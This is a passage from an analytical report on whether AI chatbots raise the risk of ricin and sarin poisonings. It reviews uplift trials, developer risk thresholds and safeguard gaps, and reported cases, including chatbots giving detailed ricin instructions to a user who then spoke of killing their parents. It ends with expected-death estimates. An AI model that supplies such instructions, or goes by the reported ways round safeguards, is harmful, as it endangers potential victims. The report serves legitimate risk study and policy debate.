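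Active Site also supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to use the product or avoid the police. Jogalekar thinks obtaining materials is the main obstacle to making sarin, and Ackerman and Jacome stress delivery. The trial could not measure whether chatbots help with either.

The models tested are also out of date. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and developers have since released several more capable generations. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the best models could do. A newer model that got the DNA sequences right would remove one of the main obstacles they observed, but users would still need hands-on laboratory skill.

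Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that such obstacles matter less than people assume, and that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge give a false sense of security. Among their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His work is closer to making a nerve agent than growing cells is, and it shows that a determined amateur can teach himself difficult chemistry. But this is a single case chosen because he succeeded, so it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. He also did it years before ChatGPT existed, so his case is evidence about the base rate and not about uplift.

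### Trials on paper

Chatbots appear to help novices far more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower end of that interval is just above the upper end of Hong's. The two ratios measure different things, since a chatbot can largely answer a question for a novice but can't do the laboratory work. Even on the computer tasks, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

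The first trials of attack planning were small and covered only biology. RAND's 2024 red-team study compared 15 teams, some with language models from 2023 and some without, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. OpenAI's early-warning study that year tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild benefit.

Both summaries come from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which also reports a much larger trial that includes chemical weapons. Amazon ran the trial on one of its models before release, with outside specialists including Gary Ackerman. The 527 participants each planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The 137 in the chemical part had taken at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject but had no degree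 in such a subject. They played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties at a public event. The trial tested neither ricin nor sarin, because the chemical part used a different agent and the biological part used a bacterium.

One group wrote plans with the internet alone, another wrote them with the model, and a third wrote them with the internet on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones were written with the model's help. To count as "material uplift", an improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The model did not improve the science in the chemical plans. In the revised chemical plans, it improved some practical parts, such as avoiding the police,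 almost enough to meet the standard.

Even that near miss may exaggerate the model's effect. People who spend another four hours on a plan will probably improve it whatever tools they have, and no group revised its plans with the internet alone.

The standard is too lenient in another respect, because it can miss a large proportional increase in a small risk. Its threshold is a tenth of the scale, which is ten percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. If a model raised the chance that an attack would succeed from 3 to 12 per cent, expected deaths would quadruple, but the verdict would still be "no material uplift".

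The experts also estimated how likely each plan was to work. Gupta and colleagues compared the averages for plans made with the model's help with what happened in 387 chemical plots from START's database:

| Outcome | Technical experts' estimate | Operational experts' estimate | Recorded plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is used | 11% | 23% | 55% |
| 100 or more casualties, including injuries | 11% | 19% | 3% |

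The technical experts thought the plans far less likely than real plots to reach the point of use, but nearly four times as likely to cause at least 100 casualties. Taken literally, their estimates mean that virtually every attack that released the agent would harm at least 100 people. Of the 214 recorded plots that reached that stage, 11 (5 per cent) harmed that many. Part of the gap arises because the participants had instructions to attack a crowd, while many real plotters had smaller aims. The gap also suggests that experts can't reliably turn a written plan into a probability of mass casualties, so their figures should not be used directly in a formula for expected deaths.

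### The developers' own tests

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with running such a trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives average scores of 25 per cent for people with the internet alone, 42 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent with Claude Opus 4. Both models ran without safeguards. The Opus 4 score was about 2.5 times the internet-only score.

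Anthropic had set a threshold of 2.8 times, equivalent to a score of 70 per cent. Opus 4 fell short at 2.5 times, but its score has a stated margin of 13 points either way, so the trial was too small to establish whether the model was above or below the threshold. A score 2.5 times as high also does not make success 2.5 times as likely. Every participant made at least one critical error, so perhaps none of the plans would have worked, even though those made with Opus 4 were much better.

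Anthropic later ran a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with PhD-level biologists who had no weapons expertise. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's tests, none of them wrote a plan that graders considered both much improved by the model and credible to carry out.

Tests on chemical weapons are much less extensive than those on biological weapons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests, has less than a page on chemical risks but several biological evaluations, including an uplift trial. The developers of Beam ran a human trial on biology, but for chemical weapons the *Beam Model Technical Report* relies on WMDP-Chem, a set of 408 multiple-choice questions that tests hazardous chemical knowledge, and says that a high score does not demonstrate operational capability. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier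 Model Safety Framework* (2026) uses the same test alongside human trials. A model can pass such a test without being able to work out why a beginner's attempt failed, which is where a chatbot might offer more than a textbook.

Anthropic gives biology priority partly because a pandemic could kill so many people. It adds in its risk report that an attacker would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic total, which would give the authorities chances to stop him. This is a reasonable way to divide a testing budget, but it leaves the chatbot's effect on attacks that kill one person or twenty largely unmeasured, and nearly all recorded ricin and sarin attacks are of that size.

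### From test results to thresholds

Developers use their tests to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be. Anthropic has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes CB-1 models as able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and deploy such weapons. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability, but acknowledged uncertainty. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry similarly concerns help to novices with known threats.

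Ricin and sarin are known weapons, so the first level is the relevant one. A model that falls short of the second level, CB-2, may still greatly help a poisoner, so news that a model "did not cross the threshold" can mislead if the threshold is CB-2.

Developers often apply these levels as a precaution rather than because they have measured a particular increase in risk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* reports that several companies added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic likewise tightened its safeguards for Opus 4 although the model had scored below the 2.8 threshold. Being unable to rule out an effect is a sensible reason for caution, but the success ratio could still be 1.1 or 5.

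Developers also have less reason to measure a model's uplift once it has the stricter safeguards. Anthropic reserves its expensive uplift trials for less capable models, where the result could change the decision about safeguards. Its report on Opus 4.6 therefore repeats the trial results for Opus 4, an older and weaker model. The most capable models, which might provide the greatest uplift, are the least likely to be tested in such trials for known weapons. MCNAIR urges Anthropic to run more tests with people, but for the CB-2 level rather than for known weapons.

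To estimate expected deaths from a threshold finding, we would also need to know how often attackers get past the safeguards, because the finding would be the same whether a few of them did or all of them. Suppose an unrestricted chatbot would double the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent, and the number of attempts and their severity stay the same. Deaths would double if every attacker got unrestricted answers. If only one in ten did, the average success rate would be 5.5 per cent and deaths would rise by a tenth.

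The safeguards can also have gaps that outsiders don't know about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking filters were not running on the contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The contractors are unlikely to include many poisoners, so the direct risk was probably small, but for those 11 months an estimate that assumed the filters were always on would have been wrong.

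Anthropic rates the overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", taking its safeguards into account. It acknowledges that predicting real attacks from test results is hard because it knows little about the attackers, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and its tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. The rating covers catastrophes, so it might not change if chatbots helped ten more people a year each poison a relative.

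### Experts reading chatbot answers

Public debate has relied less on trials than on experts judging whether a chatbot's answers are dangerous. The best-known example is *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The New York Times, April 2026). Scientists gave the newspaper more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed how to obtain, make or spread biological agents, and the newspaper showed the conversations to seven specialists. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine an attack.

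Kuhn's comment is mostly about severity. He said that experienced people often struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon. If the same is true of poisons, a trial that tests only laboratory work would miss the most harmful kind of help, which is helping people who hardly need a recipe turn a poison into a weapon.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that the information was already public and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. Anthropic's own trial supports her, since every plan in it contained a critical error. But Anthropic also treats its best models as able to give significant help with known weapons,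 so her reply can only apply to these particular answers, not to chatbots in general.

The conversations show that chatbots sometimes produce answers that worry specialists, but they can't show uplift, because nobody gave the specialists comparable answers put together from a search engine. Amazon's trial shows why that comparison matters. Its experts rated 69 per cent of the chemical plans made with the model's help as expert-level or better, yet by the study's standard those plans were scientifically no better than the ones people wrote with the internet alone.

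The people asking the questions were also unusual. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who supplied many of the conversations, has spent years probing chatbots and has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI. He knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, which the beginners in Hong's trial often could not. But David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test its chatbot, said it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. If chatbots do this reliably, a beginner would need less knowledge to get useful help, but one evening's conversation with an expert isn't enough to show that they do.

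Only one example in the article involves a new toxin. Claude gave Esvelt a recipe for one meant to sterilise rodents, and he said a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily. Anthropic disagreed. Readers cannot judge who is right, because the article does not report that anyone made the substance, and the newspaper left out many details of the conversations for fear of inspiring an attack.

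## What is known of real chatbot use by would-be poisoners

Controlled trials can't show how many people would decide on their own to try to poison someone. The only evidence on this is one newspaper investigation into what ChatGPT users asked, and a few criminal cases in which police or relatives allege that a chatbot played a part.

### The Wall Street Journal investigation

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make or use biological weapons and poisons. Most requests were about poisons, according to OpenAI figures reported by Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster. Some users received step-by-step answers that OpenAI employees thought a keen high-school biology student could follow. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some answers "deadly accurate", according to Pearl.

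One user asked about making ricin, got detailed instructions, and then wrote of intending to kill his or her parents. Of all the conversations described, this one comes closest to a plot, but it is not known to be an attempt, which would need a physical step. OpenAI closed the account, as it did with the others, and did not tell the authorities, so probably nobody checked whether the user had taken such a step.

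Many of the others may have had no plan. People put similar questions to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and sources familiar with those conversations told the newspaper that they couldn't distinguish real attempts to make weapons from users testing the chatbots' limits. Pearl thinks the report strongly implies that the ChatGPT conversations came from ordinary users rather than professional testers, but those users could include journalists, students and bored teenagers.

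The "hundreds" of users could have been detected over three months or a year. Pearl understands the newspaper to mean users whom OpenAI detected in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder takes it to mean everyone detected since then. We also don't know how many of them got a detailed answer and how many got a refusal.

OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or plans that could hurt people, tests every model before release, and can detect and interrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. It says it contacts the authorities when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. A spokesperson said the safeguards had become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. This may well be true and is consistent with the investigation, which dealt largely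 with older conversations. But the reply doesn't explain why a user who asked for ricin and then spoke of killing two people did not meet the company's standard for calling the police.

According to The Decoder's account of the investigation, OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and employees kept finding problematic answers after its release, but the company still lowered the rating that autumn. In its published account of GPT-5's safety tests, OpenAI had called the "High" rating for biology and chemistry a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company may have lowered the rating because later tests were reassuring, or because the precautions hindered legitimate use. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often because this would block health researchers, but that concern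 is not evidence that the risk had fallen.

The rating concerns severe harm, so it matters less for ordinary poisonings than it seems. Killing two parents with ricin would fall far below that level.

### The Hyderabad ricin case

The Gujarat plot Alexe describes is the clearest known case of a ricin suspect using a chatbot. On 7 November 2025, the state's Anti-Terrorism Squad stopped Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed, a doctor from Hyderabad, at a toll plaza and found three pistols and four litres of castor oil in his car. Officers soon arrested two other men. The National Investigation Agency (NIA), India's federal counter-terrorism agency, took over the case in January 2026 and charged all three in May. It alleges that they worked for handlers linked to Islamic State and planned a mass poisoning in public places. No court had yet tested the charges when IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* reported them.

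Alexe's source for the chatbot claim is Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025). Indago sells software that drafts intelligence reports, and this report also serves as an advertisement for it. The software produced the report from 17 news articles. The whole job took under two hours, and the company says nobody edited the text after the first draft. Inc. separately cites an Indian Express report that officials had recovered evidence from the doctor's ChatGPT history. Alexe, Indago and Inc. all depend on press accounts of what investigators said, most of them from the days after the arrests, so they are not three independent sources.

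Those accounts are still plausible, since investigators who seize a phone or computer can read its chat history. According to Indago, Saiyed used ChatGPT and search engines to look into materials and where to get them, but followed detailed instructions from his handler on how to prepare the poison. The Federal's *Hyderabad doctor's ricin terror plot* likewise reports that the handler, known as Abu Khadija, sent instructions over Telegram. If both are right, the recipe came from a person, and Saiyed used the chatbot for research he was also doing with search engines.

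The NIA's public statement supports this reading. As The Indian Express (2026) quotes it, the handler drew Saiyed into the conspiracy by promising to make him Islamic State's leader, or "Amir", for South Asia, and Saiyed turned his home into a laboratory. The quoted passages don't mention a chatbot. The NIA did mention ChatGPT in its charge sheet on another attack, the Red Fort car bombing in Delhi, so it doesn't always leave such details out. The omission is still weak evidence, because a press statement summarises a much longer file. But everything on the public record suggests that the handler mattered more than the chatbot for both Saiyed's motive and his instructions.

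It is also unclear whether Saiyed made any ricin. In ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, an investigator said that Saiyed had started the process but not finished it, and that police had sent samples to a forensic laboratory. The same official said the process "seemed to be perfect", which is hard to reconcile with not knowing how pure the product was. The Federal's *Quiet Hyderabad neighbourhood rattled by ricin terror plot revelation* reports that he produced ricin "on a large scale". According to Hindustan Times' *Bioterror conspiracy case*, forensic examination of the seized materials was still under way when the agency filed charges in May 2026.

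The claim of large-scale production deserves the least trust. Early reports on the case disagree even about simple facts, such as whether the doctor lived alone or with his parents. Until someone publishes a laboratory result, it is safest to rely on the investigator's account that the process was unfinished.

This case counts as an attempt under this report's definitions because the doctor allegedly took physical steps towards making the poison. It offers little support for the idea that chatbots create attackers. He had been active in Islamic State circles on social media for two years, and his handler reportedly gave him instructions and weapons and promised him a high position. He had not succeeded by the time of his arrest, even with a chatbot, a search engine, a medical degree and a private tutor. According to Indago, he also hadn't decided how to deliver the poison.

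### Two other alleged poisonings

In a lawsuit against OpenAI, James Gates of North Carolina claims that his wife used ChatGPT to plan his murder by poison. By his account, reported in Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*, he became violently ill in 2025 from an unknown cause, and months later found a note in her handwriting that made him suspect her. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder and food contamination, but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. Gates then sued in San Francisco. His claims are unproven, and the dropped charges are a reason for caution about them.

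His lawsuit makes two claims about ChatGPT, which correspond to different terms in the formula for expected deaths. The first is that it acted as an "echo chamber and amplifier" for his wife's mistrust during their failing marriage, which would affect the attempt rate. The second is that it gave her information useful for a poisoning, which would affect the success rate. Studies of uplift have looked almost entirely at the second kind of help. If sympathetic replies from a chatbot can turn resentment into a plan, a laboratory trial would never detect it, because the participants don't begin with a grievance against anyone.

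OpenAI said it had banned the user and given information to the police for their investigation. OpenAI and other companies have argued in similar lawsuits that a chatbot's output is free speech and that product liability law doesn't cover it. A court could decide the case on that point without finding out what happened in the Gates household.

In the other case, police in Mumbai arrested a 39-year-old man from Pune in June 2026 on suspicion of handing out poisoned capsules at a religious procession. Two people who took them fell ill, and officers recovered 14,900 more capsules, according to IANS's *Hatred towards his own community*. Police sources told IANS that his preparations included "AI-assisted research" (*Rat poison, AI searches, secret Mumbai hideout*). In October, the Telugu-language daily Andhrajyothy (2026) reported a 700-page charge sheet and about 15,000 intended victims.

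If the allegations are true, this attack went further than the Hyderabad plot, since a harmful substance reached people. It didn't involve ricin or sarin, and the poison was a commercial product, so the attacker didn't need a recipe. If would-be poisoners switch to products like this, ricin's long history of failure is a poor guide to their chances of success. The claim about AI came from unnamed police sources within days of the arrest, and "research" could mean anything from one idle question to weeks of planning. Police also say that the man had been waiting for the festival for more than a year, which suggests that his grievance predated any help he got with the details.

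### Bombings

Bombers have left better evidence of chatbot use than poisoners have. In January 2025, a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Officials said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. In May, Guy Edward Bartkus died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four other people. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that the authorities cited records of him researching explosives on a chat application they did not name.

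These records prove only that people used chatbots. Bomb recipes had already been online for 30 years, and another man allegedly helped supply Bartkus with large amounts of chemicals, which a chatbot could not do.

The Red Fort bombing in Delhi in November 2025 killed 11 or 12 people, depending on the source. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) reports that, according to the NIA, one of the accused, Jasir Bilal Wani, used ChatGPT to research rockets carrying explosives. But a car bomb caused the deaths, so the reported research into a different device does not show that ChatGPT contributed to them.

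| Case | Reported use of a chatbot | Basis for the claim | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad, 2025 | Research on materials and suppliers | Press accounts of the investigation | None |
| Gates, 2025 | Alleged help with a plan to poison a husband | A lawsuit, after prosecutors dropped charges | One man ill, cause unproven |
| Mumbai, 2026 | "AI-assisted research" | Unnamed police sources | Two people ill |
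| Las Vegas, 2025 | Questions about explosives and ammunition | Law enforcement officials | Explosion outside a hotel |
| Palm Springs, 2025 | Questions about explosives | Chat records cited by the authorities | Bomber dead, four others injured |
| Red Fort, Delhi, 2025 | Research on rockets | NIA charge sheet | 11 or 12 dead, from a car bomb |

Pearl's impression is that chatbots have so far mostly given attackers general advice and encouragement rather than major new abilities. He cites a New York Times report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumps they then used in an attack. He points out that a good book on motocross would probably have helped them too.

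### Why these cases can't show that chatbots cause attacks

Most people who plan something now look it up with whatever tool they normally use. As more people use chatbots, more attackers will have used one, even if chatbots have no effect on violence. The same happened with the web. British terrorism offenders increasingly learned online, but Gill and colleagues found that their number barely changed. A count of only the cases that involved web browsing would have shown an alarming rise.

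We could make the same mistake with lists of AI incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, logged the Wall Street Journal's findings in its AI incident monitor as *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), with a summary written by AI. The monitor only includes events that involve an AI system. It leaves out a ricin plotter who used a library book, so we can't use it to compare plotters with and without chatbots. To estimate an effect on the attempt rate, we would have to count all poison plots before and after chatbots spread, whatever sources the plotters used.

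The known cases leave out poisonings that a chatbot prevented by refusing to answer, giving a useless answer, or persuading an angry spouse to call a lawyer instead. No crime followed, so there is no police file. The known cases also leave out those in which a chatbot helped a poisoner who was never caught, and nobody knows which group is larger.

### How to calculate the conversion rate

To go from the number of people asking about poisons to the number of attempts, we need the conversion rate:

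conversion rate = people who ask a chatbot about a poison and then make an attempt ÷ people who ask

Both numbers are unknown. For the denominator, the number of people who ask, we have only the "hundreds" of users whom OpenAI noticed. ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so far more people must have asked it about ricin, for instance after watching *Breaking Bad*. Counting accounts would also count some people more than once, because they have several accounts or ask several chatbots. We know little about the numerator, the number of those people who attempt an attack, because OpenAI did not report the users it banned, so the police had no reason to look into what they did next. An attempt may also go unnoticed, or the police may catch the attacker and never examine his chat history.

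With invented numbers, the range looks like this:

| Attempts by people who had asked | People who asked | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 (alarming conversations only) | 1 in 300 |
| 5 (four of them undiscovered) | 300 (alarming conversations only) | 1 in 60 |
| 1 | 300,000 (anyone who asked about a poison) | 1 in 300,000 |
| 5 (four of them undiscovered) | 300,000 (anyone who asked about a poison) | 1 in 60,000 |

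The highest rate is 5,000 times the lowest. Each can be right for the group it describes, but applying it to another group can give a badly wrong estimate. If 1 in 60 alarming users makes an attempt, applying that rate to all 300,000 people who were ever curious gives 5,000 attempts a year, while the world has seen perhaps 70 ricin cases in several decades.

If OpenAI or the police had followed 300 of the flagged users for a year and found no attempts, we could estimate an upper limit on how often such users attempt an attack. By the calculation used earlier for ricin plots, the 95 per cent upper bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 per cent, so the result would still be compatible with a rate of up to three attempts per 300 such users.

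Even a perfectly measured conversion rate would not be uplift. Some of those who ask and then attempt would have made an attempt anyway. The number that matters is:

extra attempts = people who ask × (conversion rate − rate at which the same people would have attempted without the chatbot)

Suppose 1,000 people ask and five make an attempt, but four of the five had already decided to and would have used a search engine if they had no chatbot. The conversion rate is 0.5 per cent, but the chatbot has added only one attempt. If the charges are true, the Hyderabad doctor resembles the four. The user who spoke of killing his or her parents could resemble the four or the fifth, or may have made no attempt.

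The conversion rate might also be high because of who asks. If chatbots refused so reliably that only the most determined people kept asking, the rate would rise while the number of attempts fell.

### Chat logs can expose a plot

A plotter who asks a commercial chatbot for help, unlike one who reads a library book, leaves a written record of his intentions with a company that can read it. Chatbots could therefore reduce the number of successful attacks, even if they help attackers in other ways.

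We can work out how much detection it would take to cancel the help. Suppose chatbots multiply the number of successful attacks by *r*, and chat logs then allow the police to stop a share *d* of those attacks. The total stays where it was if:

*r* × (1 − *d*) = 1, so *d* = 1 − 1 ÷ *r*

If chatbots would otherwise raise the number of successful attacks by half, police would have to use chat logs to stop a third of all attacks that would otherwise succeed to cancel the increase. They would have to stop half if chatbots would double the number, and about 9 per cent if chatbots would raise it by a tenth. So if the uplift is small, even occasional reports to the police could outweigh it, but only for attackers who use monitored chatbots.

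So far, chat logs seem to have been more useful after the event than before it. A confidential tip-off led police to the Hyderabad doctor, according to ThePrint. In Mumbai, officers on duty at the procession questioned the suspect, and in North Carolina the husband went to the police himself. No AI company raised the alarm in any of these three accounts. The Palm Springs records came to light only after the bomb had gone off. The ricin conversation that OpenAI found is the one clear example of a company having a warning before any known crime, and OpenAI did not pass the warning on.

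In the past, would-be poisoners often gave themselves away by talking to people. If they ask a chatbot instead, the police get no tip unless the company reports the conversation.

Alexe suggests that companies look for patterns, such as several questions about toxins in one session, and log these as coded events instead of having staff read whole conversations. Pseudonymous totals would show trends, and a company would review an individual case only above a set threshold. She also wants companies to share information about misuse, which would help if a banned user moves to a competitor. Her scheme would supply part of the missing denominator for the conversion rate. But preventing a particular poisoning would still require someone to read the conversation and decide whether to identify the user.

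### Should companies have to report users?

US federal law doesn't require AI companies to refuse requests about weapons or poisons, or to report users who make such requests. Some states have passed their own rules. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed requiring companies to report signs that users are seeking information on weapons of mass destruction or posing other serious threats, according to Newsit's *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων*. Until such a bill passes, each company sets its own standard for reporting users, and OpenAI's is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

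Waiting for an imminent threat before acting makes more sense with a man who says he is loading a gun than with a would-be poisoner. Someone who has just read how to make ricin may be weeks from having any, or may never get that far. By the time the danger is imminent, he may have stopped talking to the chatbot. A company that waits until then will therefore tend to miss poisoners while it can still see their chats.

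Supporters of a legal duty to report can also point out that banning a user is a weak response to a real threat. A banned user still has his intentions, the instructions he has already received, and every other chatbot, whereas the police can visit him, ask questions and warn the people in danger. Companies also have a commercial reason not to report, because customers may leave a service that passes their conversations to the police. If the law applied to every company, none would have to fear being the only one to report.

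IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that the companies argue they need discretion to deal with threats without disrupting legitimate research. Privacy is the other common objection to mandatory reporting, and worries about holding back the industry have also helped keep reporting voluntary. Toxicologists, novelists, nurses and worried parents all ask about poisons. Someone who fears that a relative is poisoning him may ask the same questions as a poisoner. Some people who ask are thinking of harming themselves, and a visit from counter-terrorism officers could make things worse for them.

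If automatic filters wrongly flagged one prompt in a million, 2.5 billion prompts a day would produce 2,500 false alarms daily, or more than 900,000 a year. Nobody would send all of those to the police, but a company facing fines for failing to report would send too many, and officers would soon stop reading them.

The value of a duty to report chatbot users to the police depends mostly on what triggers it. As an invented example, suppose a company's staff confirm that 1,000 users had alarming conversations about poisons in a year, and ten of them are planning an attack. A duty to report them all would send the police to 990 harmless people. If the law covered only users who ask how to make a poison and also say they want to hurt someone, it might cover 50 people, six of them dangerous. Police would then visit 44 harmless people and miss four plotters. The narrow rule should nearly always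 waste less police time per plot found, because a stated wish to hurt someone is much stronger evidence of a plot than curiosity about ricin.

The case for the narrow version is stronger. It would have covered the user who spoke of killing their parents, and it would spare almost everyone who is merely curious. However, a few people who were joking or testing the system would have an unpleasant conversation with a police officer.

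A duty of this kind might not stay useful for long, because it can cover only services whose operators can see the conversations. People can already run other models on their own computers, including versions that no longer refuse requests, and Pearl guesses that uncensored equivalents of the most advanced models of 2026 may be about two years away. Careful plotters would probably switch to them first, especially if companies were known to report users. But past ricin plotters were often careless, mailing letters that voiced grudges traceable to them and buying from undercover agents, and plotters like them might stay with the well-known chatbots.

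## A worked estimate for ricin and sarin, and the studies that would narrow it

There is enough evidence to fill in the expected-deaths formula for ricin, although some of the numbers depend on two or three cases. Most of the numbers for sarin have to be guesses. In the tables below, "data" marks a value from the record of the poison itself, "analogy" one from other weapons or a laboratory trial, and "judgement" one not based on any measurement. All figures are worldwide.

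### Ricin before chatbots

The estimate starts from the rate of 0.85 recorded plots a year derived earlier from Roul's count, which has a statistical lower limit of 0.6. The high value, about 3.6 a year, combines START's two collections. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports 51 ideological events involving ricin over 31 years, or 1.6 a year, and the criminal collection adds nearly two a year.

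These sources count plots, including some that never reached a physical step, so the first two rows of the table are plots per year and the share of plots that end in use on people. Counting only attempts wouldn't change the result. If only half of all plots were attempts, the attempt rate would be half as high and the success rate twice as high.

The success rate of 5 per cent comes from two uses in about 40 of Kiesel's non-state incidents. With so few cases, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 17 per cent. In START's data on 74 ideological incidents involving any biological agent from 1990 to 2011, the perpetrators used the agent in 26 per cent. That figure is a poor substitute because it includes agents that are easier to obtain than ricin.

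Severity has three parts: deaths per ordinary use, the share of uses that kill ten or more people, and the average death toll of those larger attacks. In the five or so known uses of ricin on people, by governments and others, one person died, which gives 0.2 deaths per ordinary use. None of them killed ten or more people, so the other two values have to come from other weapons.

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) analysed 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007. In the last ten years of that period, about 8 per cent of deadly attacks killed at least ten people. If one ricin use in five is deadly and 8 per cent of those kill ten or more, then about 1.7 per cent of all ricin uses kill ten or more. This is probably too high, because most of the attacks involved bombs or guns and many ricin plotters want to kill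 a particular person. The middle value of 0.2 per cent is a judgement.

Clauset and Woodard also found that tolls of ten or more roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of a toll of *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^−α, with α about 2.4. The average toll of such attacks is then:

10 × (α − 1) ÷ (α − 2) = 10 × 1.4 ÷ 0.4 = 35 deaths

| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots a year | 0.6 (data) | 0.85 (data) | 3.6 (data) |
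| Share of plots that end in use on people | 1% (data) | 5% (data) | 17% (data) |
| Deaths per ordinary use | 0.1 (judgement) | 0.2 (data) | 1 (judgement) |
| Share of uses that kill ten or more | 0.01% (judgement) | 0.2% (judgement) | 1.7% (analogy) |
| Mean deaths in such an attack | 10 (judgement) | 35 (analogy) | 43 (analogy) |
| Mean deaths per use | 0.10 | 0.27 | 1.7 |
| **Expected deaths a year** | **0.0006** | **0.011** | **1.0** |

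In the middle column, the mean is 0.998 × 0.2 + 0.002 × 35 = 0.27 deaths per use. Expected deaths are 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.27 = 0.011 a year, or one death every 87 years. That fits the record of one known killing by ricin in 47 years, which a government carried out.

The high column implies about 49 deaths over the same 47 years, so its values can't all be right unless doctors and police have missed dozens of murders. One reason the high values don't fit together is that searching harder for ricin cases mostly turns up more failures, so a high count of plots goes with a low success rate.

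Missed murders could still throw off the middle estimate more than anything else. If one person a year died of ricin poisoning that nobody recognised as murder, the true baseline would be nearly 90 times as high.

### What a chatbot could add for ricin

The three values for the attempt multiplier (1, 2 and 5) are judgements. The number of British terrorism offenders stayed flat during the web years, which suggests the true value is closer to 1 than to 5. The success multipliers are drawn by analogy from Hong's virus trial, where 1.4 was the pooled estimate and 0.7 and 2.6 were the ends of its interval. The trial tested only laboratory work, so using these figures here assumes that chatbots help as much with the rest of an attack.

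| Attempts | Success | Uses that kill ten or more | Arithmetic | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | × 1 | 0.2% | 0.85 × 5% × 0.27 | 0.011 |
| × 1 | × 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.85 × 3.5% × 0.27 | 0.008 |
| × 1 | × 1.4 | 0.2% | 0.85 × 7% × 0.27 | 0.016 |
| × 2 | × 1 | 0.2% | 1.7 × 5% × 0.27 | 0.023 |
| × 2 | × 1.4 | 0.2% | 1.7 × 7% × 0.27 | 0.032 |
| × 5 | × 1 | 0.2% | 4.25 × 5% × 0.27 | 0.057 |
| × 2 | × 1.4 | 1.7% | 1.7 × 7% × 0.79 | 0.094 |
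| × 5 | × 2.6 | 1.7% | 4.25 × 13% × 0.79 | 0.44 |

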